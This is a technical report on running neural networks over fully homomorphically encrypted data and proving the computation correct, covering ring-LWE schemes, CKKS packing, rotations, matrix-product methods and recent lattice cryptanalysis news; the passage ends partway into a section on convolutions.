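# Neural-Network Inference on Encrypted Data, and Proofs That It Was Computed Correctly

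## The task: a server runs a network on data it cannot read

Encrypted inference means running a trained neural network on data that stays encrypted the whole time. A client owns the data and holds the only secret key. A server receives the encrypted data, runs the network on it without decrypting it, and returns an encrypted result that only the client can read. This is possible with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets someone without the secret key add and multiply the encrypted numbers. FHE keeps the data secret, but it does not let the client check whether the server ran the right network. Cryptographers therefore try to combine it with proofs of correct computation.

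A hospital wants to know how likely a patient is to need readmission, and a cloud company sells predictions from a network it has trained for this purpose. Regulations forbid the hospital to reveal the patient's file to the company. Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) used this case in *Crypto-Nets* to motivate neural networks that run on encrypted data, and medicine has remained the standard example. *CryptoUNets* (2025), a paper on outlining structures in biomedical images, lists diagnostic images and patient histories among the data that legal and ethical rules keep inside clinics, and cites the European Union's data protection regulation as a further limit on sharing.

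The hospital has other options. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, go through them for large language models, where the example is a clinician who wants a summary of a patient's history:

- The hospital could run the model on its own machines, if the company is willing to release the model and the hospital has the hardware.
- It could send the data to a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. Several companies sell this already. The hospital then has to trust the maker of the chip.
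- The two parties could compute the answer jointly by exchanging many messages (multi-party computation), at the price of heavy network traffic.
- With FHE, the hospital has to trust neither the server nor the chip, and the price is a great deal of extra computation.

### The exchange

With FHE, the hospital and the cloud company go through these steps:

1. The hospital generates its keys. The secret key never leaves the building. The public key lets anyone encrypt a message for the hospital. A third set, the evaluation keys, consists of helper keys that the server needs in order to compute on ciphertexts, and the hospital uploads these once.
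2. The hospital writes the patient's record as a list of numbers, encrypts the list, and sends the ciphertexts.
3. The server evaluates the network on the ciphertexts. Every intermediate result is itself a ciphertext.
4. The server sends back the last ciphertext, which contains the prediction.
5. The hospital decrypts it.

(For a language model there is a small step before the encryption. As Lim and colleagues describe current systems, the client's own device splits the text into tokens and turns the tokens into vectors of numbers, and the client encrypts the vectors.)

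Write Enc and Dec for encryption and decryption, Eval for the server's step, x for the record and f for the network. The scheme has to satisfy

Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x).

A scheme can satisfy that equation without delegating any work. As Gentry points out in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, the server could return the original ciphertext with a description of f, and the client's "decryption" could consist of decrypting x and then computing f(x). The definition of FHE therefore also requires compactness, meaning that the result must be no larger than a fresh ciphertext and no harder to decrypt, however complicated f is.

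The definition of secrecy is strict too. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to guess which. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than a coin flip. Encryption must therefore be random, so that the same message gives a different ciphertext each time. If the hospital sends the same record in March and again in June, the cloud company cannot tell from the ciphertexts that the two match.

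In Gentry's analogy, a jeweller named Alice doesn't trust her workers. She locks the gold and diamonds in a transparent glovebox and gives it to a worker, who assembles a ring through the gloves but can't take anything out. Alice unlocks the box when the ring is finished.

### What the network computes

For this report, a neural network alternates between two operations. The first is a matrix product, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights the company fixed during training. The second is an activation function, which the network applies to each sum separately. Two common activation functions are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, t), and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

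Suppose a network with one output and made-up weights predicts a patient's risk of readmission from their age and number of earlier stays. For a 70-year-old with 2 earlier stays, it computes 0.03 × 70 + 0.4 × 2 − 3 = −0.1, and the sigmoid turns −0.1 into about 0.475, a 47.5% risk. In the encrypted version, the server holds Enc(70) and Enc(2) and knows its own weights. It multiplies the first ciphertext by 0.03 and the second by 0.4, adds the results, and subtracts 3 to get Enc(−0.1), without seeing the 70 or the 2.

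FHE offers addition and multiplication. A finite number of these operations can only compute a polynomial, and the sigmoid and ReLU are not polynomials. Addition and multiplication on single bits are still enough to build any digital circuit, since x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). But working bit by bit is slow, so most encrypted inference instead computes on whole numbers or approximate real numbers and replaces each activation function with a polynomial close to it.

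In *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, Kun (2026) ran a small network that detects credit card fraud. It takes 82 input numbers and has linear layers of widths 128, 64 and 2, with sigmoids between them. On one processor thread, a prediction took about 2 seconds on encrypted data and about half a millisecond on plain data, so encryption made it roughly 4,000 times slower. This is one of the easy cases, because all the client's data fits into a single ciphertext.

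The server's work also can't depend on the values in the encrypted data. To skip half of the hospital's ciphertexts as irrelevant, the server would need information about their contents, which would already be a leak. A lookup in a sorted list is therefore no longer quick under encryption, because the server has to touch every entry. This restriction matters less for neural networks than for most programs, since an ordinary feed-forward network performs the same multiplications and additions for every patient anyway.

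### Two guarantees

The hospital wants two things from the exchange.

Confidentiality means that the server learns nothing about the record. In FHE this covers the input, the output and everything in between, as long as nobody breaks the underlying cryptography. (The server still sees how many ciphertexts arrive, and when.)

Integrity means that the number the hospital decrypts is the one that the agreed network gives on the record it sent.

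The first does not imply the second. The server can encrypt "2% risk" under the hospital's public key and return that ciphertext for every patient. It has learned nothing about anyone, so confidentiality is intact, and the hospital decrypts a perfectly plausible prediction. (The converse fails as well: a server that reads the record in the clear may still compute the right answer.)

The jewellery analogy hides this problem. Alice can see whether the finished ring is the one she ordered, but the hospital gets back 0.02 and has nothing to compare it with. Xie and colleagues, in the caption to their diagram of the exchange, describe the results as "guaranteed to be correct". The encryption does guarantee that decryption gives the network's output if the server evaluates the network, but nothing in the exchange checks that the server did so.

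The client also cannot rely on the usual defence against tampering. Conventional encrypted messages usually carry a tag that stops matching if someone alters the ciphertext, but in FHE the server is supposed to alter the ciphertext. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) traces the whole integrity problem to this property, which cryptographers call malleability. A server that can turn Enc(x) into Enc(f(x)) can also turn it into an encryption of something else.

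Whether FHE is sufficient depends on what one assumes about the server, and cryptographers use two standard assumptions. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server may do anything, such as run a smaller network, return a constant, or send back ciphertexts crafted to provoke an error. FHE is sufficient against an honest-but-curious server, which is assumed to compute the result correctly.

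Viand and colleagues think that assumption is reasonable in some deployments, such as trusted institutions cooperating on their own data, or a company that uses FHE only to comply with a regulation. They consider it too weak for many others, because an outsider can break into an otherwise honest server, and because a malicious server can use wrong answers to attack the secret key, so a loss of integrity can also compromise confidentiality.

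A rented server can return a wrong result even without malice. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, list misconfigured machines, corrupted storage and faulty hardware among the possible causes, and add that providers don't have strong incentives to ensure correctness. Running the job on several machines and comparing the answers helps only if the machines don't all fail in the same way, and cloud machines tend to be alike. Rechecking a small sample of the answers helps only if errors are frequent, because it misses rare ones.

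### The vocabulary of proofs

The remedy with the fewest assumptions is for the server to return its result with a proof that the result is correct. The terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, and *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) is the standard textbook.

The prover, here the server, makes a claim and has to back it up. The claim is "this is what the agreed network gives on your ciphertexts". The verifier, here usually the client, checks the claim. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a false claim fails, except with a tiny probability, whatever the prover tries. Succinctness means that the proof is very short compared with the computation. In the systems relevant here, checking the proof also takes much less work than repeating the computation.

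A cheating prover has a "tiny probability" of success because the verifier makes random checks and the prover can get lucky. Textbook definitions let a cheating prover succeed up to a third of the time. If honest provers always pass, the verifier can require 81 successful runs in a row, which reduces a cheating prover's chance of success to at most (1/3)^81, less than 2^(−128). In practice, designers usually choose parameters that make a single run about that safe.

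Many practical systems are also sound only against provers with limited computing power. A false proof may exist, but finding it would require breaking some piece of cryptography. Thaler uses the word "argument" only for these systems. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short argument sent as a single message, so the server can attach it to the result.

The proof is useful to the hospital only if it is succinct. The hospital could always check the answer by redoing the server's work, but it would need the company's weights and a lot of hardware, and with those it could have run the network itself.

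### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of computing on encrypted data is almost as old as public-key cryptography. *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) describes a small loan company that keeps its encrypted records on a rented, time-shared computer and wants to know its average loan, or how many loans exceed $5,000. The paper also shows that if the computer can encrypt numbers of its choice and see whether one hidden number is larger than another, it can decode any record by binary search. It compares the record with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until one of them is larger, then narrows the range. Modern FHE avoids this because the result of a comparison is itself encrypted. The paper tentatively offered a few sample schemes, and *On Privacy Homomorphisms* (Brickell and Yacobi) later broke the four that supported addition. Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic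 Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* (2009) gave the first scheme that could evaluate any function. Its central idea was bootstrapping, in which the server runs the scheme's own decryption procedure under encryption.

Research on checking someone else's computation began separately. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In 1991, Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wrote that one reliable PC could monitor "a herd of supercomputers" running untrusted software. This was impractical for a long time, partly because even an honest prover had to do far too much work. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gave an interactive proof in which the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation, while the verifier's time grows roughly with the length of the input plus the depth of the circuit (the number of steps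 that have to happen one after another). This suits wide, shallow computations such as matrix products.

The two lines of research were combined within a year of the first FHE scheme. *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009) described a protocol in which a client sends its input in hidden form and gets back a hidden result with a proof, which it can check in time proportional to the length of the output. The client must first do a computation about as large as the function itself, but only once, because it can reuse the result for later inputs. The protocol was far too slow to use, and Walfish and Blumberg left protocols of this kind out of their later survey of working systems for that reason. Meanwhile, research on neural networks used encryption alone. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) showed how to convert an already trained network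 into one that runs on encrypted data. As late as 2023, Viand and colleagues found that virtually all FHE schemes and applications still assumed an honest-but-curious server.

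## Encryption in a polynomial ring

Encrypted inference mostly uses FHE schemes that work on polynomials with thousands of coefficients. One polynomial can encode a list of numbers, and one multiplication processes the whole list. The schemes differ in where they put the message, but they use the same ring and form of ciphertext. The numbers in the example below are small enough to check by hand, and far too small to be secure.

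### The ring

Choose a power of two N and a large whole number q, the modulus. An element of the ring R_q is a polynomial with N coefficients,

c₀ + c₁X + … + c_(N−1)X^(N−1),

in which only the remainder of each coefficient modulo q matters. Cryptographers usually write the remainders between −q/2 and q/2, so that it makes sense to speak of a small one. Modulo 10^6, for instance, 999,999 is the same as −1, and −1 is small.

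Addition works coefficient by coefficient. Multiplication works as in school algebra, with the extra rule X^N = −1, which turns all higher powers back into lower ones. With N = 2,

(3 + 2X)² = 9 + 12X + 4X² = 5 + 12X.

Every coefficient of a product depends on every coefficient of both factors. If one factor is random, the product looks scrambled, and the encryption relies on this.

### Encrypting, decrypting and adding

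The client's secret key is a polynomial s with small coefficients, usually −1, 0 and 1. To encrypt a message polynomial m, the client multiplies it by a scaling factor Δ, draws a completely random polynomial a from R_q and a polynomial e with small random coefficients (the noise), and computes

b = −a·s + Δm + e.

The ciphertext is the pair (b, a). Anyone who knows s can compute b + a·s, which cancels the mask and leaves Δm + e. Dividing by Δ gives m with a small error.

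Take N = 2, q = 10^6, Δ = 100, s = 1 − X, a = 317 + 42X, e = 1 − X and the message m = 3 + 2X. Then a·s = 359 − 275X, and

b = (−359 + 275X) + (300 + 200X) + (1 − X) = −58 + 474X.

The server sees b = −58 + 474X and a = 317 + 42X. The client computes b + a·s = 301 + 199X, divides by 100 and gets 3.01 + 1.99X.

The scheme would be insecure without the noise e. If e were zero, anyone who could guess a single message would know a·s = Δm − b, a system of N linear equations in the N coefficients of s, and could solve it. With noise, the equations are only approximate, and Gaussian elimination amplifies the errors until they swamp the solution. The ring-LWE assumption (short for "learning with errors" over a ring) is that no efficient algorithm can tell pairs (−a·s + e, a) from pairs of random ring elements. If it holds, b hides Δm as well as a random mask would.

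(This version of encryption needs the secret key. For a public key, the client publishes an encryption of zero. Anyone can multiply both halves of it by a small random polynomial, add some fresh noise to each half, and add Δm to the first.)

The server adds two ciphertexts by adding their corresponding halves. The sum (b + b′, a + a′) decrypts to Δ(m + m′) + e + e′, so both the messages and the noise add. Multiplying a ciphertext by a number the server knows, such as a network weight, is nearly as easy. To multiply by the weight 0.03, the server scales it by 100 and multiplies both halves by 3. The result is 0.03 times the message, at a scale of 100 × 100.

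### Multiplying two ciphertexts

Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work. Decryption computes b + a·s for each ciphertext, so the server needs something that decrypts to the product

(b + a·s)(b′ + a′·s) = bb′ + (ab′ + a′b)·s + aa′·s².

The server doesn't know s, but it can compute the three coefficients, which I'll write d₀ = bb′, d₁ = ab′ + a′b and d₂ = aa′. Cryptographers call this step the tensor product. Squaring the toy ciphertext gives

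- d₀ = −221,312 − 54,984X
- d₁ = −76,588 + 295,644X
- d₂ = 98,725 + 26,628X

The client, who knows that s² = −2X, can combine these into d₀ + d₁·s + d₂·s² = 51,000 + 119,798X. This is exactly the square of 301 + 199X, and it is about 10^4·(5 + 12X), where 5 + 12X is the square of the message. Most of the error comes from the cross term 2Δ·m·e, which is 1,000 − 200X here, so the noise in a product grows with the size of the messages.

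The result now has three parts instead of two, and the client needs s² to decrypt it. Multiplying two such results would give five parts, and the number would keep growing with further multiplications. Key switching brings the ciphertext back to two parts. The client uploads an encryption of s² under s as one of its evaluation keys. Ideally, the server would multiply this encryption by d₂ to get a two-part encryption of d₂·s², then add that to d₀ and d₁ to get an ordinary two-part ciphertext.

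Multiplying the encryption of s² directly by d₂ fails because the server also multiplies the encryption's noise by d₂, whose coefficients can be as large as q. If that noise is 1 − X, the error is d₂·(1 − X) = 125,353 − 72,097X, which is as big as the message.

The server therefore first splits d₂ into digits:

d₂ = (5 + 8X) + 10·(2 + 2X) + 100·(7 + 6X) + 1,000·(8 + 6X) + 10,000·(9 + 2X).

The client has supplied separate keys that encrypt s², 10s², 100s² and so on. The server multiplies each digit polynomial by the matching key and adds the products. The sum still contains d₂·s², but now only single digits multiply the noise. If every key has noise 1 − X, the total error is 55 − 7X.

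Using smaller digits reduces the noise but requires more evaluation keys. Practical implementations use a few very large digits and keep the evaluation keys modulo a larger number P·q. The server divides by P at the end, which reduces the noise by a factor of P.

### Rescaling and levels

After one multiplication, the message has scale Δ² = 10^4 instead of Δ = 100. If the server did not reduce the scale, the next squaring would raise it to 10^8, and soon the scaled message would no longer fit below q.

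Rescaling restores the scale but reduces the modulus. The server divides both halves of the ciphertext by Δ, rounds to whole numbers, and from then on works modulo q/Δ. This works because b + a·s equals the scaled message v plus some multiple k·q of the modulus. Dividing by Δ gives v/Δ + k·(q/Δ), so the new ciphertext encrypts v/Δ under the smaller modulus. With this s, rounding adds an error of at most 1.5 to each coefficient.

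In the example, rescaling by 100 leaves q = 10^4, and the ciphertext decrypts to about 510 + 1198X, ignoring small errors from rounding and key switching. The client reads this as 5.10 + 11.98X, while the true value is 5 + 12X.

Squaring again should give −119 + 120X. The scaled value is −1,175,104 + 1,221,960X, but the server is working modulo 10^4, which can only distinguish coefficients between −5,000 and 5,000. The client would see 4,896 + 1,960X, divide by 10^4, and get 0.49 + 0.20X, with no warning that the result is wrong. If the client had started with q = 10^10, the modulus would now be 10^8 and the second square would fit.

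The client must decide in advance how many successive multiplications the server can do. For L multiplications, it chooses q ≈ q₀·Δ^L, where q₀ leaves room for the final result, and the ciphertext then has L levels. Each multiplication followed by rescaling uses one level, including multiplication by a weight, which also raises the scale. Two multiplications need separate levels only if one uses the result of the other. The product of eight ciphertexts therefore takes seven multiplications but only three levels if the server multiplies the eight in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two together.

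A server that runs out of levels has to stop or bootstrap. Until then, each rescaling shortens the coefficients, so later operations take less computation than earlier ones.

### Many numbers in one ciphertext

CKKS, the scheme most encrypted inference uses for approximate real numbers, packs N/2 numbers into one polynomial. The equation X^N = −1 has N complex solutions in N/2 conjugate pairs. A polynomial with real coefficients is determined by its values at one solution from each pair, and these N/2 values are the slots. To encode a list, the client finds the polynomial that takes the listed values at the chosen points, multiplies it by Δ and rounds its coefficients.

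Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point. The rule X^N = −1 holds at the points used here, so applying it doesn't change those values. One ciphertext multiplication therefore multiplies N/2 pairs of numbers at once. Kun's fraud detector fits its 82 inputs into one ciphertext this way.

With N = 4 there are two slots, enough for the patient from the first section, who is 70 years old and has had 2 earlier stays. The slots are the values at ζ = (1 + i)/√2 and at ζ⁵ = −ζ. The polynomial with values 70 and 2 there is about

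36 + 24.04X − 24.04X³,

and with Δ = 100 the client encrypts 3,600 + 2,404X − 2,404X³.

Addition and multiplication act on each slot separately, so a weighted sum of the inputs also needs a way to move values between slots. A rotation shifts all the values cyclically. The server performs it by replacing X with X⁵ everywhere, or with another power of X for a longer shift. Since X⁴ = −1, this turns the polynomial above into 3,600 − 2,404X + 2,404X³, whose slots are 2 and 70. The server makes the same substitution in both halves of the ciphertext. The result decrypts under s(X⁵) instead of s(X), and key switching converts it back, using a separate evaluation key for each rotation distance. A rotation uses no level, but the key switching makes it about as slow as multiplying two ciphertexts.

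For the patient, the server multiplies the slots by 0.03 and 0.4 to get (2.1, 0.8), rotates a copy to get (0.8, 2.1), and adds the two. Both slots now hold 2.9, and subtracting 3 gives −0.1, the input to the sigmoid.

### Splitting the modulus and multiplying quickly

In practice, q has hundreds or thousands of bits, while processors multiply 64-bit numbers. Implementations therefore choose q as a product of primes of roughly 40 to 60 bits and store each coefficient as its remainders modulo these primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders determine the coefficient, and the server can add and multiply separately for each prime. With q = 13 × 17 = 221, the number 12 becomes (12, 12) and 15 becomes (2, 15). Multiplying the remainders gives 24 and 180, which reduce to (11, 10), the remainders of 12 × 15 = 180.

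Because the primes are close to Δ in size, the server can rescale by dividing by the last prime in the list instead of by Δ. It then drops that prime, so each level corresponds to one prime.

Multiplying two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients by the school method takes about 4.3 billion multiplications for each prime. The number-theoretic transform (NTT) avoids most of them by using the same idea as the slots. It evaluates both polynomials at the N solutions of X^N = −1, multiplies the values, and converts the result back to coefficients. The solutions here are whole numbers modulo the prime instead of complex numbers, so there is no rounding. They exist if the prime leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2N.

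For N = 2 and the prime 17, the solutions of X² = −1 are 4 and 13, since 4² = 16 = −1 modulo 17. To square 3 + 2X:

1. Evaluate it at 4 and 13, which gives 11 and 29, or 12 modulo 17.
2. Square the values: 121 and 144, or 2 and 8 modulo 17.
3. Find the polynomial with these values at 4 and 13. It is 5 + 12X, as before.

A fast transform, organised like the fast Fourier transform, needs about (N/2)·log₂N multiplications, or roughly half a million for N = 65,536. Multiplying two polynomials takes three transforms. Key switching takes many more, because the server splits polynomials into digits using their coefficients but multiplies them using their values, so it has to keep converting between the two.

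CKKS systems for neural networks typically use N = 32,768 or 65,536. At the usual security level, N = 65,536 allows a total modulus of about 1,700 bits, including the extra factor P for key switching, and halving N roughly halves that. If P takes 300 bits, the remaining 1,400 bits can be split into 28 primes of 50 bits, which allows at most 27 levels. A fresh ciphertext then takes about 23 megabytes and holds 32,768 numbers. An evaluation key with five digits takes about 140 megabytes, and the server needs one for multiplication and one for each rotation distance.

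### CKKS, BFV, BGV and TFHE

The main scheme families differ mostly in how they keep the message apart from the noise.

| Scheme | What b + a·s contains | Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKKS | Δm + e | approximate real or complex numbers, N/2 slots |
| BFV | Δm + e, with Δ about q/t | whole numbers modulo t, up to N slots |
| BGV | m + t·e | whole numbers modulo t, up to N slots |
| TFHE | Δm + e, with m only a few bits long | usually one small message per ciphertext |

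In CKKS, the noise changes the last digits of the message and is treated like any other rounding error. BFV and BGV are exact as long as the noise stays below a limit. For the toy message 3 + 2X with t = 10, BFV would multiply the message by 100,000. With noise 1 − X, the client would see 300,001 + 199,999X, then divide by 100,000 and round to get exactly 3 + 2X. BGV would leave the message unscaled and multiply the noise by t. The client would see (3 + 2X) + 10·(1 − X) = 13 − 8X and reduce the coefficients modulo 10 to get 3 and 2.

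Neural networks tolerate small errors, and their weights are fractions, which suits CKKS. Rescaling acts like dropping the trailing digits after a multiplication on a pocket calculator. BFV and BGV have no equally cheap way to round the message itself, so the scaled numbers grow with every layer, and t must be large enough for the largest. (The noise in a decrypted CKKS result can also leak information about the secret key, if the client shares the result.)

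TFHE works with small parameters, often N between 1,024 and 2,048, and bootstraps after almost every operation. Bootstrapping can also apply any lookup table to the message, which makes functions such as ReLU exact on small numbers. But the server has to bootstrap each number separately, whereas CKKS processes thousands at once.

### What the security rests on

All four schemes are secure if LWE, or its ring version, is hard. Attacks usually treat it as a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. For an encryption of zero, e = b + a·s. The triples (u, v, t) with u = a·v + b·t modulo q, where u and v are polynomials and t is a whole number, form a lattice. The point (e, s, 1) in this lattice is unusually close to the origin because e and s are small, and anyone who finds it has the secret key. Other points are typically at a distance that grows like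 √q, so (e, s, 1) is easier to find when q is larger compared with the noise.

FHE needs such long polynomials because its modulus is very large relative to its noise. ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard of the US standards agency NIST, has q = 3,329, N = 256 and noise coefficients of at most 3. CKKS has noise of about the same size but a modulus of up to 1,700 bits, so it needs a much larger N to be secure.

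*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) illustrates the effect for LWE without a ring. It gives an algorithm that provably takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), slightly less than exponential in the dimension n, if the modulus is large enough relative to the error. The gain is tiny in practice, since ln ln n is about 2.4 at n = 65,536. The proof also assumes independent random vectors, which ring-LWE doesn't provide.

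Nobody has proved that ring-LWE is hard, so designers choose N and q by estimating how many operations the best known attacks would take. Walter's *Estimating the Security of Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* describes the standard tool for this, the Lattice Estimator, which both NIST's post-quantum project and the ISO effort to standardise homomorphic encryption have used. "128-bit security" means that the fastest attack in the estimate takes about 2^128 operations. A better attack lowers the figure for existing ciphertexts too. Uploading an encryption of s² under s requires a further assumption, circular security, which nobody has derived from ring-LWE.

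### The lattice results of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published several results on lattices that its own model had found. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured lattices, meaning lattices that come from a ring like the one above. Two weeks earlier the company had shown the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel gives the running time, up to polynomial factors, as

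n^(poly(k)·log n),

where n is the degree of the ring (N above) and the rank k is the number of ring elements in each block of the lattice. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial. Leaving out all constants, n^(log₂ n) is 2^225 for n = 32,768 and 2^256 for n = 65,536. The exponent grows by about 14%, whereas for earlier attacks it roughly doubles when n doubles and everything else stays the same.

The constants are so large, though, that CIRG estimates even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. The panel expects improvements soon, and thinks the open question is whether they will make practical systems easier to break. It also reports that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices.

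NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Those standards cover key exchange and signatures, not FHE. (Two days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that the two companies had also found weaknesses in other cryptography now in use. These are unrelated to the lattice papers.)

CIRG points out that the new algorithm's speedup appears as n grows, while ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and raise k for higher security. CKKS instead uses a single ring element as its secret and gets its security from a large n, where the algorithm gains most. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says the standards are safe for now partly because their degrees are small, from 256 to 1,024. FHE degrees are 32 to 64 times larger than the top of that range.

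That makes FHE a natural place to look for weaknesses, but it is not evidence of a break. CIRG says that the algorithm covers "some versions" of ring-LWE, and Ryan adds that the modulus, error size and rank all strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. The panel's estimates of the resources needed for an attack cover only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The ML-KEM figures can't simply be carried over to a 1,700-bit modulus, which would need its own analysis.

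The first reactions were more alarmed. Before the paper was out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he thought the constants made the attack impractical. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his later update, which stresses that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, and that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve this. The dependence on rank is somewhat reassuring for ML-KEM, but less so for schemes that keep the rank as low as possible.

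A separate line of attack needs no quantum computer. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, presents a derivation that ChatGPT wrote under his prompting. It treats ring-LWE with a secret made of zeros and ones and a modulus that is a power of two, as TFHE usually has. The attacker can reduce every equation modulo a much smaller power of two, just above the range of the noise, and solve the smaller problem using a recent theorem on contracting tensor networks. But the method takes subexponential time only when the noise is very small, and Smart describes the document as an exposition and rules out any practical advantage at realistic sizes.

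Other claimed attacks have failed. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for some LWE parameters. *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* (Smart, 2024) began working out the consequences for FHE, among other things, and Chen withdrew the claim within days. In August 2026 Daniel Simon posted a draft with a similar claim. By the middle of the month Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry had proved that the algorithm cannot work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts. Their proof still held after Simon's revision in October.

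If structured lattices failed, Aaronson expects post-quantum cryptography to fall back on unstructured ones and accept larger keys. FHE would lose much more from the same switch, because a ring ciphertext holds N message coefficients in 2N numbers, while a plain LWE ciphertext needs n + 1 numbers for a single message. It would also lose the number-theoretic transform and the slots, at least in the form that makes encrypted inference practical today.

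## Matrix multiplication on packed ciphertexts

With two inputs per patient, a single rotation was enough to line up the terms of the sum. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs and about as many outputs, and each output is a different weighted sum of all the inputs. A rotation moves every slot at once, so the server can't shift one value on its own.

In the usual setting, the server knows the weights and only the data is encrypted. The most direct method works through the n × n weight matrix row by row. The server multiplies the ciphertext by the first row, which leaves the n terms of the first output in n different slots. To add them up, it rotates a copy by one place and adds it, rotates a copy of the result by two places and adds that, then by four, and so on. After log₂ n rotations, every slot holds the first output.

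The server repeats this for every row. It then multiplies each result by a mask, a vector with a one in a single slot and zeros elsewhere, and adds up the masked ciphertexts. The whole product takes n·log₂ n rotations and two levels, one for the weights and one for the masks.

### The diagonal method

Halevi and Shoup proposed a better arrangement in 2014. The server multiplies by the diagonals of the matrix instead of its rows. Diagonal i, or diag_i, holds in slot k the weight from row k and column k + i, where the columns start again from the left after the last one. Write rot_i(x) for the input x rotated i places to the left. Then the output is

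y = Σ diag_i · rot_i(x), for i from 0 to n − 1,

with slot-by-slot multiplication. This works because slot k of rot_i(x) holds input number k + i, and slot k of diag_i holds the weight of that same input in output k. Over all the diagonals, slot k collects every term of its own sum exactly once.

Take the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3, 4), (5, 6, 7, 8), (9, 10, 11, 12) and (13, 14, 15, 16), and x = (1, 2, 3, 4).

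| i | diag_i | rot_i(x) | product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 6, 11, 16) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 12, 33, 64) |
| 1 | (2, 7, 12, 13) | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (4, 21, 48, 13) |
| 2 | (3, 8, 9, 14) | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (9, 32, 9, 28) |
| 3 | (4, 5, 10, 15) | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (16, 5, 20, 45) |

The products add up to (30, 70, 110, 150), which is the right answer. The server needs three rotations, or n − 1 in general, and only one level.

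(A vector is usually shorter than the ciphertext. If its length divides the number of slots, the client can fill the slots with copies of it, and rotating the ciphertext then rotates every copy.)

### Baby steps and giant steps

Rotating a diagonal costs almost nothing, because the server knows the weights and only has to reorder a list. The server can therefore multiply first and do part of the rotating afterwards, once for a whole group of diagonals. In the example:

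1. Rotate x by one place to get (2, 3, 4, 1).
2. Multiply diag_0 by x and diag_1 by the rotated x, and add. This gives (5, 33, 81, 77).
3. Shift diag_2 and diag_3 two places to the right, in the clear, to get (9, 14, 3, 8) and (10, 15, 4, 5). Multiply them by the same two ciphertexts and add. This gives (29, 73, 25, 37).
4. Rotate the second sum by two places, to (25, 37, 29, 73), and add it to the first. The result is again (30, 70, 110, 150).

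That took two rotations instead of three. In general, the server splits the n diagonals into n₂ groups of n₁. It makes n₁ − 1 small rotations of x (the baby steps) and then one large rotation for every group except the first (the giant steps). When n₁ and n₂ are both near √n, the total is about 2√n rotations. For n = 4,096, the width of the smallest LLaMA language model, the server makes 126 rotations instead of 4,095.

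Garimella, Neda and colleagues (2025), in *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels*, compared baby-step giant-step with a row method that packs several rows into one plaintext. On a layer from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the row method needed 24,579 rotations and baby-step giant-step needed 272. The measured speedup on such layers was at most 13.7 times, smaller than the reduction in rotations, presumably in part because the server still has to multiply by every diagonal.

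### What a rotation costs

Lim and colleagues rank bootstrapping as the slowest operation, followed by rotations and products of two ciphertexts, which are slow because they need a key switch. In *FEnc²*, Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured about 4.8 milliseconds for a rotation on a graphics processor at N = 65,536, compared with 0.15 milliseconds for an addition or a multiplication by known numbers. They attribute about 70% of the running time of some large image networks to rotations.

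At the 140 megabytes per rotation key estimated earlier, keys for 4,095 distances would take about 570 gigabytes, and keys for the 126 distances used by baby-step giant-step would take about 18 gigabytes. The client could upload keys only for the powers of two, but then a single rotation could require up to twelve key switches. Garimella and colleagues found that memory traffic is the main limit on the speed of both rotations and ciphertext products, so a processor with faster arithmetic would spend much of its time waiting for data.

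When the server rotates the same ciphertext by many distances, as it does in the baby steps, it can save some work by doing the digit splitting once and reusing the digits for every distance. Cryptographers call this hoisting, and a later version extends it to the giant steps.

### Convolutions

Networks for images mostly use convolutions. In a convolution with a 3×3 filter, each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixel at the same place and its eight neighbours, with the same nine weights everywhere in the image.

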